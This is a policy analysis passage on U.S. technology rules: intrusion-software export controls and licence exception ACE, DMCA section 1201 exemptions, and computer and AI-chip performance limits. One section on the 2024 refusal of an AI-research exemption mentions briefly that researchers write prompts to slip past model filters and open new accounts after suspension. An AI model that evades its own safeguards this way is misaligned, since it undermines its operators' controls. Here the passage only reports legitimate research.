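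They also objected to the second stage of the control. Software engineers make progress by automating work, and the control covered tools that automate the writing of exploits. Defenders need such tools because a working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous and should be fixed first. In his comment on the American proposal, Bratus (2015) added that the control would cover the sealed test environments in which antivirus companies run captured malware, because these environments are specially designed to "communicate with" intrusion software. His other examples included hacking competitions, paid training courses and tools that recover files from ransomware.

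Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends data out of a computer without informed permission. This is closer to the harm of spying, because a government cannot spy on someone without receiving data. But their definition would cover most apps that carry advertising, because it requires an interface that tells the user about all recipients of the data, and few of those apps have one. They thought ordinary phone apps were safe because phones ask for permission, but a phone's request for access to a user's location does not normally name everyone who will receive it. Their proposal would also miss a tool that takes over a computer to damage it and sends nothing back.

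### The American proposal and its withdrawal

In May 2015, BIS proposed to put the 2013 text into American law in a considerably stricter form. Under its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. BIS stated that the entries covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. It would have refused licences by default for products with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. The proposal would also have removed the exemption for mass-market software.

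The negotiators had not wanted to burden researchers, but BIS knowingly covered penetration-testing products. It expected to soften the effect by issuing broad licences, and it asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

The proposal drew almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the official notice of the later rule. Symantec, FireEye and other security firms said that its definition of intrusion software covered legitimate products that protect a computer by hooking into its software, according to Hinck. Bratus worried that explaining an unpublished technique to one of his foreign graduate students could count as an export. Even Privacy International, which had campaigned against the spyware trade, found in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the proposal lacked clear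 protection for research.

BIS withdrew the proposal. It could have written a milder one, but many complaints concerned the Wassenaar text itself, and in March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, said that the United States would try to remove the controls. The other members refused to narrow them that December. A year later they agreed to several changes:

- The entries for tools now refer to the "command and control" of intrusion software, in place of operating or communicating with it.
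- Products limited to basic software updates are excluded.
- The entries for know-how no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

According to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting*, vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them. Incident response means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. The first change probably exempts the sealed test environments, because running malware to observe it is not the same as commanding it. The wording still covers tools that generate exploits.

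### Licence Exception ACE

The United States adopted the controls in an interim rule of October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. The rule included a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), whose current text appears in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. ACE reverses the default in the 2015 proposal by allowing most exports without a licence and listing the buyers and uses that still require one.

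For example, an American researcher might have an unpublished method for building an exploit and no reason to suspect that anyone will use it to break into a system without the owner's permission.

| Recipient | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker in China that must fix the flaw | No | Vulnerability disclosure |
| Private researcher in Germany | No | ACE covers most destinations |
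| Private researcher in China, with no fix under way | Yes | ACE excludes most private buyers there |
| Bank in China | No | ACE favours banks, insurers and hospitals |
| State research institute in China, with no fix under way | Yes | Government user |
| Anyone, once the method is public | No | The rules do not cover published know-how |

The exception also lets American researchers share such methods with most foreign colleagues inside the United States, which resolves much of Bratus's concern about his students. The limits still apply to people from embargoed countries and to those acting on behalf of certain governments.

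BIS received only 12 comments this time, down from almost 300. The drop suggests that the changes met the main complaints, though some critics may have tired of a dispute that had lasted since 2013. The remaining objections concern how much an exporter has to find out. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, called the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow set of exports. An exporter must establish, for instance, whether a foreign telecoms company or airline is at least 25% state-owned, which would make it count as a government user. One company warned that having to check for government ties would discourage work with foreign researchers who hunt for bugs.

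In the final rule of May 2022 (Federal Register, 2022), BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to make such checks but thought them necessary, since a government could otherwise obtain the tools through a contractor. It added a detailed list of government users. The burden seems modest by BIS's figures. In 2020 American exporters made 980 shipments in the existing categories that the rule affected, and 120 of them went to countries where ACE would generally not apply. BIS estimated the cost of compliance at $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody offered another figure.

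Others objected that the two protected activities are too narrow. Researchers often share techniques to prevent future attacks or to learn, without any particular flaw to fix. BIS replied that much of what the commenters described, such as the tactics of known attackers, was never controlled, and it promised guidance instead of an amendment. This answer covers general information about attackers but does not help the private researcher in China in the table. Paid courses on building exploits also remain a problem, because the teaching materials are not public. The definition of intrusion software, which drew the first objections, has not changed. Hinck noted in 2018 that it might still cover legitimate security tools that serve neither disclosure nor incident response.

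### Sorting by product or by activity

The encryption notes depend on a product's main purpose and market, whereas the intrusion-software exclusions depend on what the people exchanging information are doing. A phone maker can therefore classify a model once and sell millions, but a security researcher may have to assess each new recipient, including what that person will do with the information. These checks are much easier for a large firm with an export lawyer than for an independent researcher.

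A company can try to get around the product tests by presenting a general messaging app as a tool for one trade, or by selling a specialised product in shops. It could also ship a device with its encryption locked and send the unlocking code later, but this wouldn't help, because BIS controls the means of unlocking instead of the locked device. Evasion would do little damage in most cases, since anyone can already download strong encryption for free.

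Wide sale shows that a government can no longer keep encryption from its enemies, but it does not show that a hacking kit is harmless. BIS was therefore right to deny hacking tools the mass-market release in its 2015 proposal, though the rest of the proposal was too strict. A test based on activity suits these tools better, because a defender and a spy may use the same program, but exporters can lie more easily about activity. A spyware seller can describe a deal as a security test or sell through a private company that hides the real customer. ACE excludes any sale where the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool without the system owner's permission. Police nearly always use spyware without that permission, so companies that sell it to them cannot honestly use the exception, however they describe the product.

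BIS also found that sellers could evade the activity test by adding certain encryption functions to a hacking tool. The encryption entry takes priority for such tools, so exporters could use the encryption exception, which had no rule about unauthorised hacking. The 2022 rule extended the activity test to that exception. It also corrected the 2021 version, which had let exporters send any listed hacking tool to police in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan for certain investigations, when BIS had meant to allow only digital evidence.

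Some evidence suggests that the control can be applied to the products it was meant for. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling its spyware to Turkey without an export licence. But the strictness of a licence requirement depends on the government that grants the licence. Italy gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a blanket permit and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked files exposed the company's customers.

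Both sets of amendments have lasted so far. The mass-market note dates from 1998 and has had one major change, which removed its limit on key length. The primary-function test has kept the same scope since 2009, even as encryption spread to cars and kitchen appliances. The protected activities have been in the Wassenaar lists since 2017, and the text of ACE has not changed since May 2022. These intrusion-software changes have a shorter record and depend more on how officials apply them.

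Further changes to the shared lists may be harder to obtain. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that a Russian veto has blocked several proposed additions, and a growing number of states have adopted those controls on their own. Members can still agree to drop entries that no member wants to keep, and in 2025 they removed some temperature sensors and underwater cameras and lights. But narrowing the definition of intrusion software would need every member's consent, which the United States failed to get in 2016. BIS could widen the licence exception ACE to cover ordinary research exchanges without any foreign government's consent.

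## The ban on breaking digital locks and its three-year exemptions

Agencies usually don't have to review old export controls. Congress did set a fixed review schedule in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, the federal law that gave Michigan's "Super DMCA" its nickname. Section 1201 forbids people to get around digital locks on copyrighted works, and every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which users need an exemption.

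### What the ban covers

Section 1201 makes it illegal to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Congress wanted to protect companies that were starting to sell films, music and software in a form anyone could copy perfectly. But getting past the lock is illegal even if the person then copies nothing. Computer programs are copyrighted works too, so the ban covers locks on the software in a tractor or a hospital scanner as well as the encryption on a film disc. As manufacturers put software into more products, the ban covered more of them without any change in its text.

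A second ban covers products and services designed mainly to get past locks. The two bans do not match exactly, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's slides on the law, *Section 1201 of Title 17*.

| Type of lock | Getting past it | Selling a tool to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls access to a work | Illegal | Illegal |
| Only prevents copying | Legal in itself, though the copying may infringe | Illegal |

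A copyright owner can sue for $200 to $2,500 for each act. Anyone who breaks the law wilfully and for profit faces up to five years in prison for a first offence.

Congress wrote several narrow, permanent exemptions into the statute, including ones for libraries, law enforcement, reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. The one for security testing requires the permission of the computer's owner or operator, so it covers a consultant hired by a bank but not an outsider who examines the bank's system uninvited. In 2001 Ed Felten withdrew a conference paper on weaknesses in a music-protection scheme after the scheme's backers sent a letter warning of legal action under the DMCA. The music industry had invited the public to try to break the scheme. Felten presented the paper that August, after the industry said it would not sue.

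### How someone obtains an exemption

Congress delayed the ban on breaking digital locks by two years so that the Librarian of Congress could grant the first exemptions before it took effect. A House committee called this exemption procedure a "fail-safe" for lawful uses that the permanent exemptions missed.

Anyone may petition. The Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, groups the petitions into classes and takes three rounds of written comments, from supporters, opponents and then supporters again. It may also hold hearings, and it must consult the Commerce Department. The head of the office, the Register of Copyrights, then makes a recommendation to the Librarian, who issues the rule. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's recommendation in the latest completed round, sets out what the evidence must show:

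- The class includes works that copyright protects.
- The use is probably lawful, for example as fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research.
- The ban itself, and not a contract or a market trend, is what obstructs the use.
- The obstruction is happening, or will probably happen within three years, and is more than a "mere inconvenience".

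Petitioners must show that each point is more likely true than not. When it is unclear whether a use is lawful, the Register does not assume that it is.

Each exemption expires after three years. Until 2018, its supporters had to prove their case again in every round. Since then, the Copyright Office has renewed exemptions in response to a short petition unless someone offers meaningful opposition, such as evidence of new facts or a change in the law.

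The Librarian can exempt only the act of getting past a lock, because Congress gave the office no power over the ban on tools. A farmer may therefore break the lock on a tractor to repair it, but a company that sells farmers a program to do so still risks a lawsuit. Some of the permanent exemptions also cover tools.

### Garage doors and printer cartridges

One early lawsuit under section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks, concerned a product that had nothing to do with piracy. Chamberlain made garage-door openers whose remote controls sent a different code at each press. Skylink sold a universal remote that opened the same doors, and Chamberlain argued that it bypassed a lock on the copyrighted program in the opener. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument. It reasoned that customers who buy an opener are entitled to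 use its software, and that section 1201 covers only access reasonably related to a right that copyright protects. Otherwise, any manufacturer could add a short program and a simple lock to a product and control the market for its accessories.

Lexmark's printers checked each toner cartridge for a chip that gave the right response, and Static Control sold chips that imitated it. In 2003, a trial judge ordered Static Control to stop selling them. The Sixth Circuit lifted the order in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), partly because anyone who bought the printer could read its program directly from the printer's memory. The court compared Lexmark's check to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front door.

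*Chamberlain* is the more useful precedent for owners and repairers because it adds a condition that the statute's text lacks and applies it to every product. *Lexmark* depended partly on the manufacturer having left its program readable, and a careful manufacturer would encrypt it. But in 2010 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to follow *Chamberlain* in a case about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. It held that the ban on getting past access locks applies even where nobody infringes copyright. Whether the ban covers non-infringing access therefore depends partly on where the manufacturer sues.

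The exemption procedure could not have settled either dispute. Chamberlain and Lexmark sued over the sale of products, so they relied on the ban on tools, which the exemptions do not cover.

### Phone unlocking

American carriers often sell phones with a software lock that ties them to one network. Unlocking a phone lets its owner switch carriers and does not involve copying songs or films. The Librarian exempted unlocking in 2006 and again in 2010, but in October 2012 limited the exemption to phones bought before late January 2013. The Register had found that customers could now buy unlocked phones from carriers and others, and that recent court rulings made it less clear whether phone owners also owned their copies of the phones' software.

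Each step followed the exemption procedure's tests, but the result was hard to defend. Someone who bought a phone in February 2013 could break federal law by unlocking it without the carrier's permission, while a neighbour who had bought one in December 2012 could do so legally. Carriers had a legitimate interest in recovering the discounts they gave on phones, but they could protect it with cancellation fees instead of copyright law.

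More than 114,000 people signed a petition on the White House website, and the Obama administration backed them in March 2013. Congress then passed the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act, which President Obama signed on 1 August 2014. The act restored the 2010 exemption and let owners ask someone else to unlock a phone for them. Congress took about 18 months, finishing more than a year before the next scheduled round ended in October 2015. However, the act did not make the exemption permanent. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* still lists phone unlocking, and supporters had to file again by August 2026.

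### The refusal on AI research

In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to bypass access controls on generative AI models and study their biases. Academic researchers, the Hacking Policy Council and HackerOne, which runs bug-hunting programmes, supported the request and asked the Office to widen it to other harmful outputs. They called such work trustworthiness research. An exemption for security research already existed, but they doubted that it covered work such as testing whether someone could manipulate a model into racial discrimination. Groups that license the encryption on film discs objected that the wider wording could cover disc players with AI features.

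The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed that the research was valuable and found that it would probably be lawful. She recommended refusing the exemption because the evidence did not show that section 1201 was preventing the research. The researchers worked on models that companies run on their own servers, and the companies could close the account of anyone who broke their terms of service. The Librarian has no power over contracts, so an exemption would not have kept those accounts open. A paper the researchers cited made the same point about legal protection.

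Perlmutter also doubted that the researchers' methods broke the ban:

- **New accounts:** A researcher who opens another account after a suspension logs in with a valid password. Most trial courts have held that using valid credentials does not circumvent a lock, even without authorisation.
- **Rate limits:** Software that waits before sending its next request is complying with a limit on the number of requests.
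- **Safeguards:** Researchers write prompts that slip past a model's filters, but the evidence did not show that the filters control access to a copyrighted work. It was unclear whether users of such a service ever gain access to the model itself.

The U.S. Copyright Office said it based the refusal on the evidence, not on a policy judgment. Perlmutter was right that the companies' control over accounts was the main obstacle, and independent researchers already concentrated on Meta's downloadable models because nobody could suspend them there. The refusal helped researchers a little by putting on record the Office's view that section 1201 probably does not forbid their work. But a judge need not follow that view if a company sues, whereas an exemption would have given researchers a binding defence to a claim under the ban.

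The refusal also shows that the procedure awkwardly requires people who want an exemption to argue that the ban covers them, which is what an opponent would have to argue in court. If they fail to prove it, they get no exemption, and the law stays unclear.

### The round that ends in 2027

The next exemptions will take effect in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 renewal petitions and announced on 28 October 2026 that it plans to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). The first comments on the contested and new proposals are due on 7 December 2026, and the last in March 2027. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, counts 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions. One proposal would let smart television owners remove software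 that recognises what they watch.

The Librarian of Congress first granted the exemption for repairing medical equipment in 2021, at the request of independent companies that repair hospital equipment. Manufacturers' associations sued in February 2022. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exemption on 1 September 2026 in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (reproduced by LAW.co, 2026). The court accepted that repair is probably fair use, because technicians use the software to fix broken machines and do not sell copies of it. It also noted that the manufacturers had cited no evidence for their claim that the software exists mainly for repair.

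Within weeks AdvaMed, one of the associations, gave the Copyright Office sworn statements from device executives. According to Gayed, AdvaMed argued that servicing software is separate from the software that runs the machine and has its own locks, and that manufacturers license and sell it. If that is true, breaking those locks could damage a real market, so the Office had grounds to reconsider. The repair companies must now make their full case again, two months after winning in court. They keep the current exemption until October 2027.

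### How well the procedure corrects the ban

The Librarian of Congress granted two exemptions in 2000. The list in force since October 2024 has 27. They include exemptions for car repair, security research, captioning for students with disabilities, and using another maker's material in a 3D printer. The increase shows that officials grant requests, and also how far the ban reaches beyond piracy. In 2018 the Copyright Office said that many of the activities proposed for exemption seemed to "have little to do with the consumption of creative content".

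The exemption procedure is slow. In the 2024 round, petitions for new exemptions were due in August 2023 and the rule came 14 months later. A person whose need arose just after that deadline had to wait for the next one, in August 2026, and cannot have an exemption before October 2027, more than four years later. The amendments in Michigan and San Francisco were faster, but they had willing sponsors. Under the three-year schedule, people can get a hearing even if no legislator would take up their problem.

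The work of getting an exemption falls mainly on people who want to do something harmless. A first petition can be a few sentences, but petitioners must then submit evidence and legal argument in comments of up to 25 pages for each class. Their opponents are often trade associations with permanent legal staff. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026), a notice from a charity that supports free software, describes returning every three years to "claw back" rights that the DMCA took away. Streamlined renewal has made this easier, but someone still has to file. In 2023 nobody asked to renew the exemption that let people with physical disabilities get around locks on video games to use adapted controls. It lapsed the next year, although the players presumably still needed it.

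Many exemptions are also tied to particular users. The two for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections, cover researchers at accredited nonprofit colleges whose institution owns the copies or has a licence without a time limit. The Office wrote in October 2026 that these exemptions allow such researchers to break locks to compile training data for AI models. They do not cover companies or independent scholars with the same purpose. Officials sometimes need such conditions to protect the market for the works, but the resulting exemptions resemble the list of professions in the Texas drone law.

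Paul Ohm favoured laws that in effect expire, but in section 1201 Congress made the ban permanent and the exemptions temporary. If nobody acts, users lose the exemptions, which made the phone-unlocking failure possible. The Copyright Office has urged Congress to write permanent exemptions for repair and for access by people with disabilities, but users still had to petition for both in 2026. Congress could also let an exemption continue until an opponent proves that it does harm, which would keep the regular review and remove most of the burden on users. It would still have to loosen the ban on tools, since most owners of a locked tractor or phone cannot write the software to unlock it.

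## Export limits set by computer and chip performance

American export rules have long used a performance limit to separate dangerous computers from ordinary ones. Congress made the President wait before raising the limit. Ordinary computers kept reaching it, so Presidents raised it seven times between 1993 and January 2002. In October 2023, a similar limit for chips began to cover a gaming card.

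### A unit made for supercomputers

The United States wanted to stop other countries from using American supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, so in the 1990s it set export limits by rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This was an estimate of how much arithmetic a machine could do if its processors never waited for data. According to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, a single 1999 Intel Xeon processor was rated at 1,283 MTOPS, two together at 2,383 and eight together at 8,983. Stephen Bryen, a former head of the Pentagon's technology security office, told Congress that the government had invented the unit and that industry didn't use it.

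The Commerce Department classed any computer above 195 MTOPS as high-performance in 1992 and raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a history written for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The rules of January 1996 sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3 held 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. The Bureau of Export Administration (1996), as BIS was then called, aimed to ease sales of machines that were widely available or would be within two years.

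Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. In 1997 several of them shipped computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to military users in China without licences. Congress responded that November in the defence authorisation act for 1998, whose text appears in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce or another reviewing agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

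The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report on whether other countries sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The new figure took effect 180 days later. The wait applied only to this notice figure, so the President could still raise the licence limits at once.

In *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000), a House Committee on Armed Services hearing, GAO testified that it had counted 938 notices of planned computer sales in about 13 months. Officials let 828 of these sales (88%) go ahead without a licence. They required licence applications for 101 others and approved only 16 of those. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group that tracks nuclear proliferation, told the committee that the notices had stopped a sale to the company that ran India's plutonium-producing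 reactors. He thought filling in a form and waiting ten days was a small burden by comparison.

### The Power Mac G4

On 26 July 1999 President Clinton reported to Congress that he would raise the notice threshold from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, but the waiting period delayed the change until 23 January 2000. In September 1999 Apple began selling the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for ordinary customers. Its 400-megahertz chip was rated at 2,469 MTOPS, so the computer exceeded a limit the President had already judged out of date.

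Apple used the export limit in an advertisement. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes the ad's claim that the government had classified a personal computer "as a weapon", while Pentium PCs were "harmless". Intel's fastest Pentium III at the time was indeed under the limit, at 1,710 MTOPS, but AMD's Athlon, another chip for ordinary PCs, exceeded it at 2,130.

Apple's advertisement for the G4 exaggerated the law. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) let civilians in Tier 3 countries buy computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence from August 1999. Until January 2000, selling a G4 to a designer in Shanghai still required a notice and a ten-day wait. Only a military buyer needed a licence from the start.

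A notice was still a serious obstacle for a product sold in shops. Dan Hoydysh, who represented American computer makers at the hearing, said they sold through chains of distributors, but the rules required them to name the final user before export. He said companies had lost sales or made products less capable to get under the limit. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) listed China, Vietnam, Pakistan and much of the Middle East among the affected markets, and reported that Apple's marketing director, David Moody, did not expect a quick solution.

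Congress had written the law for supercomputers and had not intended it to cover desktops. Even people who wanted strict controls did not defend applying it to them. Bryen warned the committee against relaxing controls on large machines, but he saw no purpose in controlling desktop computers, since factories all over the world made them. He wanted a formula based on the features that distinguish supercomputers, such as dozens or hundreds of processors with very fast access to shared memory. Milhollin defended the 2,000 figure and predicted that raising it would send at least 100 American computers to weapons sites, but his examples were sales to institutes rather than to consumers.

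### The successive limits

The Tier 3 limits in the table come from the Bureau of Export Administration's notices, McLoughlin and Fergusson's history, and a Commerce Department summary published with a White House (2006) letter. Figures are in MTOPS except in the last row.

| Change announced | Licence needed above (civilian buyers) | Notice needed above | New notice figure in force |
|---|---|---|---|
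| October 1995 | 7,000 | None until Congress set 2,000 | February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 23 January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 14 August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 26 February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 20 March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops | April 2006 |

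By the time one notice limit took effect, the President had usually announced the next or was about to. The 6,500 limit had been in force for nine days when the White House proposed 12,500 in February 2000. CCRE's *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*, a statement from the computer makers' lobby, welcomed the proposal and predicted that new chips would soon make it obsolete. In October 2000, Congress cut the wait before a new limit took effect to 60 days.

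The licence limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in six years, doubling about every 15 months. If computers improved at that pace, a figure that was right on the day of the President's report would be about a quarter too low after 180 days and about a tenth too low after 60. The shorter wait therefore removed most of the delay the statute itself caused. Since 2001 the notice and licence figures have also been the same, so the notice no longer adds a separate burden.

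The act also required Commerce to check in person that each exported computer above the limit was where it should be. In January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, some of them for computers that were no longer powerful enough to be controlled. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing these provisions.

### What the auditors objected to

GAO criticised the government mainly for raising the limits without good reasons. In 1999 it found that the President's report had left out the required national security assessment and discussed the health of the computer industry instead. The report had also concluded that no limit could separate computers with significant military uses from those without them. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the example of the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed with a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, less than half as powerful as a G4 by this measure. The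 government therefore set the limits just above the performance of computers that makers were about to sell in bulk. In August 2000 it expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be common within months, so it set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) argued that the whole system was ineffective, because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licence limit. Raising the limit helped with the desktops it had needlessly covered in 1999 but did nothing about clusters. GAO added that MTOPS depended too heavily on a chip's clock speed and ignored how fast it could fetch data from memory. Two machines with the same rating could differ by a factor of two in real performance.

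The forecasts could be wrong too. In January 2002 President Bush more than doubled the limit, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, because industry had said that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten for its report *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one made such a machine. In 2001 exporters had filed only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and Commerce had approved 15, so the old limit was not obstructing much trade. The State Department replied that clusters made control impossible, but a Pentagon analysis had found that a cluster was not equal to a single large machine. GAO's argument was stronger, because the availability of clusters weakened the case for controls but did not justify setting the limit at 190,000.

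The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000. State Department officials worried that later agreements would be harder to reach if the United States acted alone.

### Weighted teraflops

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into American rules the following April. The new measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision that scientific simulations typically need. It multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which are built to apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop, or a trillion weighted operations a second.

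For example, an ordinary processor that completes four such operations per cycle at 2.5 gigahertz has a peak rate of 10 billion a second, or 0.01 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.003 weighted teraflops. A machine needed 250 of these processors to reach the 2006 limit of 0.75, so no desktop came close to the limit.

The formula still measured theoretical speed, and the reporting duty remained. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) criticised the report on the new limit for the same kind of gaps as before. President Obama's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Regarding High-Performance Computer Export Controls* set the limit at 3.0, four times the 2006 figure.

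Preparing the report could take much longer than the 60-day wait. The Wassenaar members agreed on one increase in December 2009, but Congress did not receive the President's report until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The report on a change agreed in December 2015 went to Congress on 1 June 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. In 2017 President Trump made the Commerce Secretary responsible for preparing these reports. The act still gives the figure 2,000 MTOPS, although the regulations stopped using that unit in 2006.

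### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS began to control exports of advanced chips, mainly to keep China from training powerful AI models. The limits apply to individual chips, including those used to build a cluster, and are not subject to the 1998 act's waiting period.

Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing figure of at least 4,800. The processing figure was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results, so link speed seemed a sensible way to identify the chips suited to that work. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second and a processing figure of 4,992.

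Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold a version of its next chip, the H100, with slower links as the H800. Both were legal and kept the full processing power of the originals. The restrictions applied only to chips that met both the processing-power and link-speed conditions, so Nvidia needed to fail only one. It reduced link speed because that was the smaller sacrifice.

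BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped link speed and used two other numbers:

- **Total processing performance (TPP)** is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of trillions of times per second that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The 2 is there because each such step contains two operations.
- **Performance density** is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres.

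Exporting a chip to China requires a licence if the chip has a TPP of 4,800 or more, or if it is a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. BIS added the density test because a buyer could otherwise combine many small, efficient chips, much as buyers had combined small computers in the 1990s. A lighter procedure applies to a middle band of data-centre chips.

The control does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. This exempted nearly all phones, laptops and gaming cards, whatever their density.

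### One gaming card through the formula

Nvidia's RTX 4090 was the fastest gaming card on sale in 2023. At 16-bit precision it can do about 165 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second, so its TPP is 2 × 165.15 × 16, or about 5,285. The same calculation at 32-bit precision gives only about 2,640, but the rule uses the highest result for any bit length. Dividing the TPP by the chip's area of about 609 square millimetres gives a density of about 8.7. As a consumer product, the card would have been exempt if its TPP were below 4,800, but it exceeded that limit by 10%.

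| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 64 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Free | Notice |
| RTX 4090 D | 64 | 4,707 | 7.7 | Free | Free |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The notice in the table comes from a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. Under it, an exporter tells BIS at least 25 days before sending a covered consumer chip, or a data-centre chip in the middle band, to China. BIS then either lets the sale proceed or requires a licence. The procedure resembles the one Congress created for computers in 1997, though the wait is longer. It also has the drawback that Hoydysh described, since a maker of gaming cards seldom knows who will end up with them.

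The RTX 4090 differs from the G4 because BIS expected the control to cover a few of the fastest gaming cards and wrote the exception partly for them. BIS had a reason to watch large orders, since buyers can install gaming cards in servers and use them for AI. But the control still covers too much, because it also applies to someone buying one card to play games.

In December 2023 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D for China. It has about a ninth fewer processing units than the standard RTX 4090, which puts its total processing performance (TPP) 93 points below the limit. The same card would have needed a licence if Nvidia had sold it for data centres, because of its performance density. Nvidia also made a reduced version of the faster RTX 5090 for China when it launched that card in January 2025.

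### Three different tests of a limit

MTOPS was a poor proxy for military danger, because weapons designers could do useful work on computers far below any limit. It was a better proxy for how scarce a computer was, but fast computers stopped being scarce each time manufacturers improved their chips. TPP is closer to the harm that BIS had in mind, because training an AI model consists largely of the multiplications that it counts. The condition about data centres is also important, because it spares ordinary customers even when their cards are fast. But TPP ignores memory speed, an omission that GAO had also criticised in MTOPS. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, with a TPP just under one limit and a density under another. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running finished models.

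BIS can revise the chip limits much faster than the President could raise the notice figure for computers. In October 2023 it first gave companies 30 days' notice of new limits, then applied them to Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips within a week. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. By July it had told the company that it would grant such licences. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That range included Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800 and had previously faced a presumption of refusal. The decision followed President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales in return for a 25% share of the revenue.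 BIS had finally set a figure for memory bandwidth, but in a rule that relaxed the control. The fast procedure corrects mistakes only if officials want to use it for that. They took a year to deal with the A800, and they left the 4,800 limit for gaming cards unchanged when the next generation arrived.

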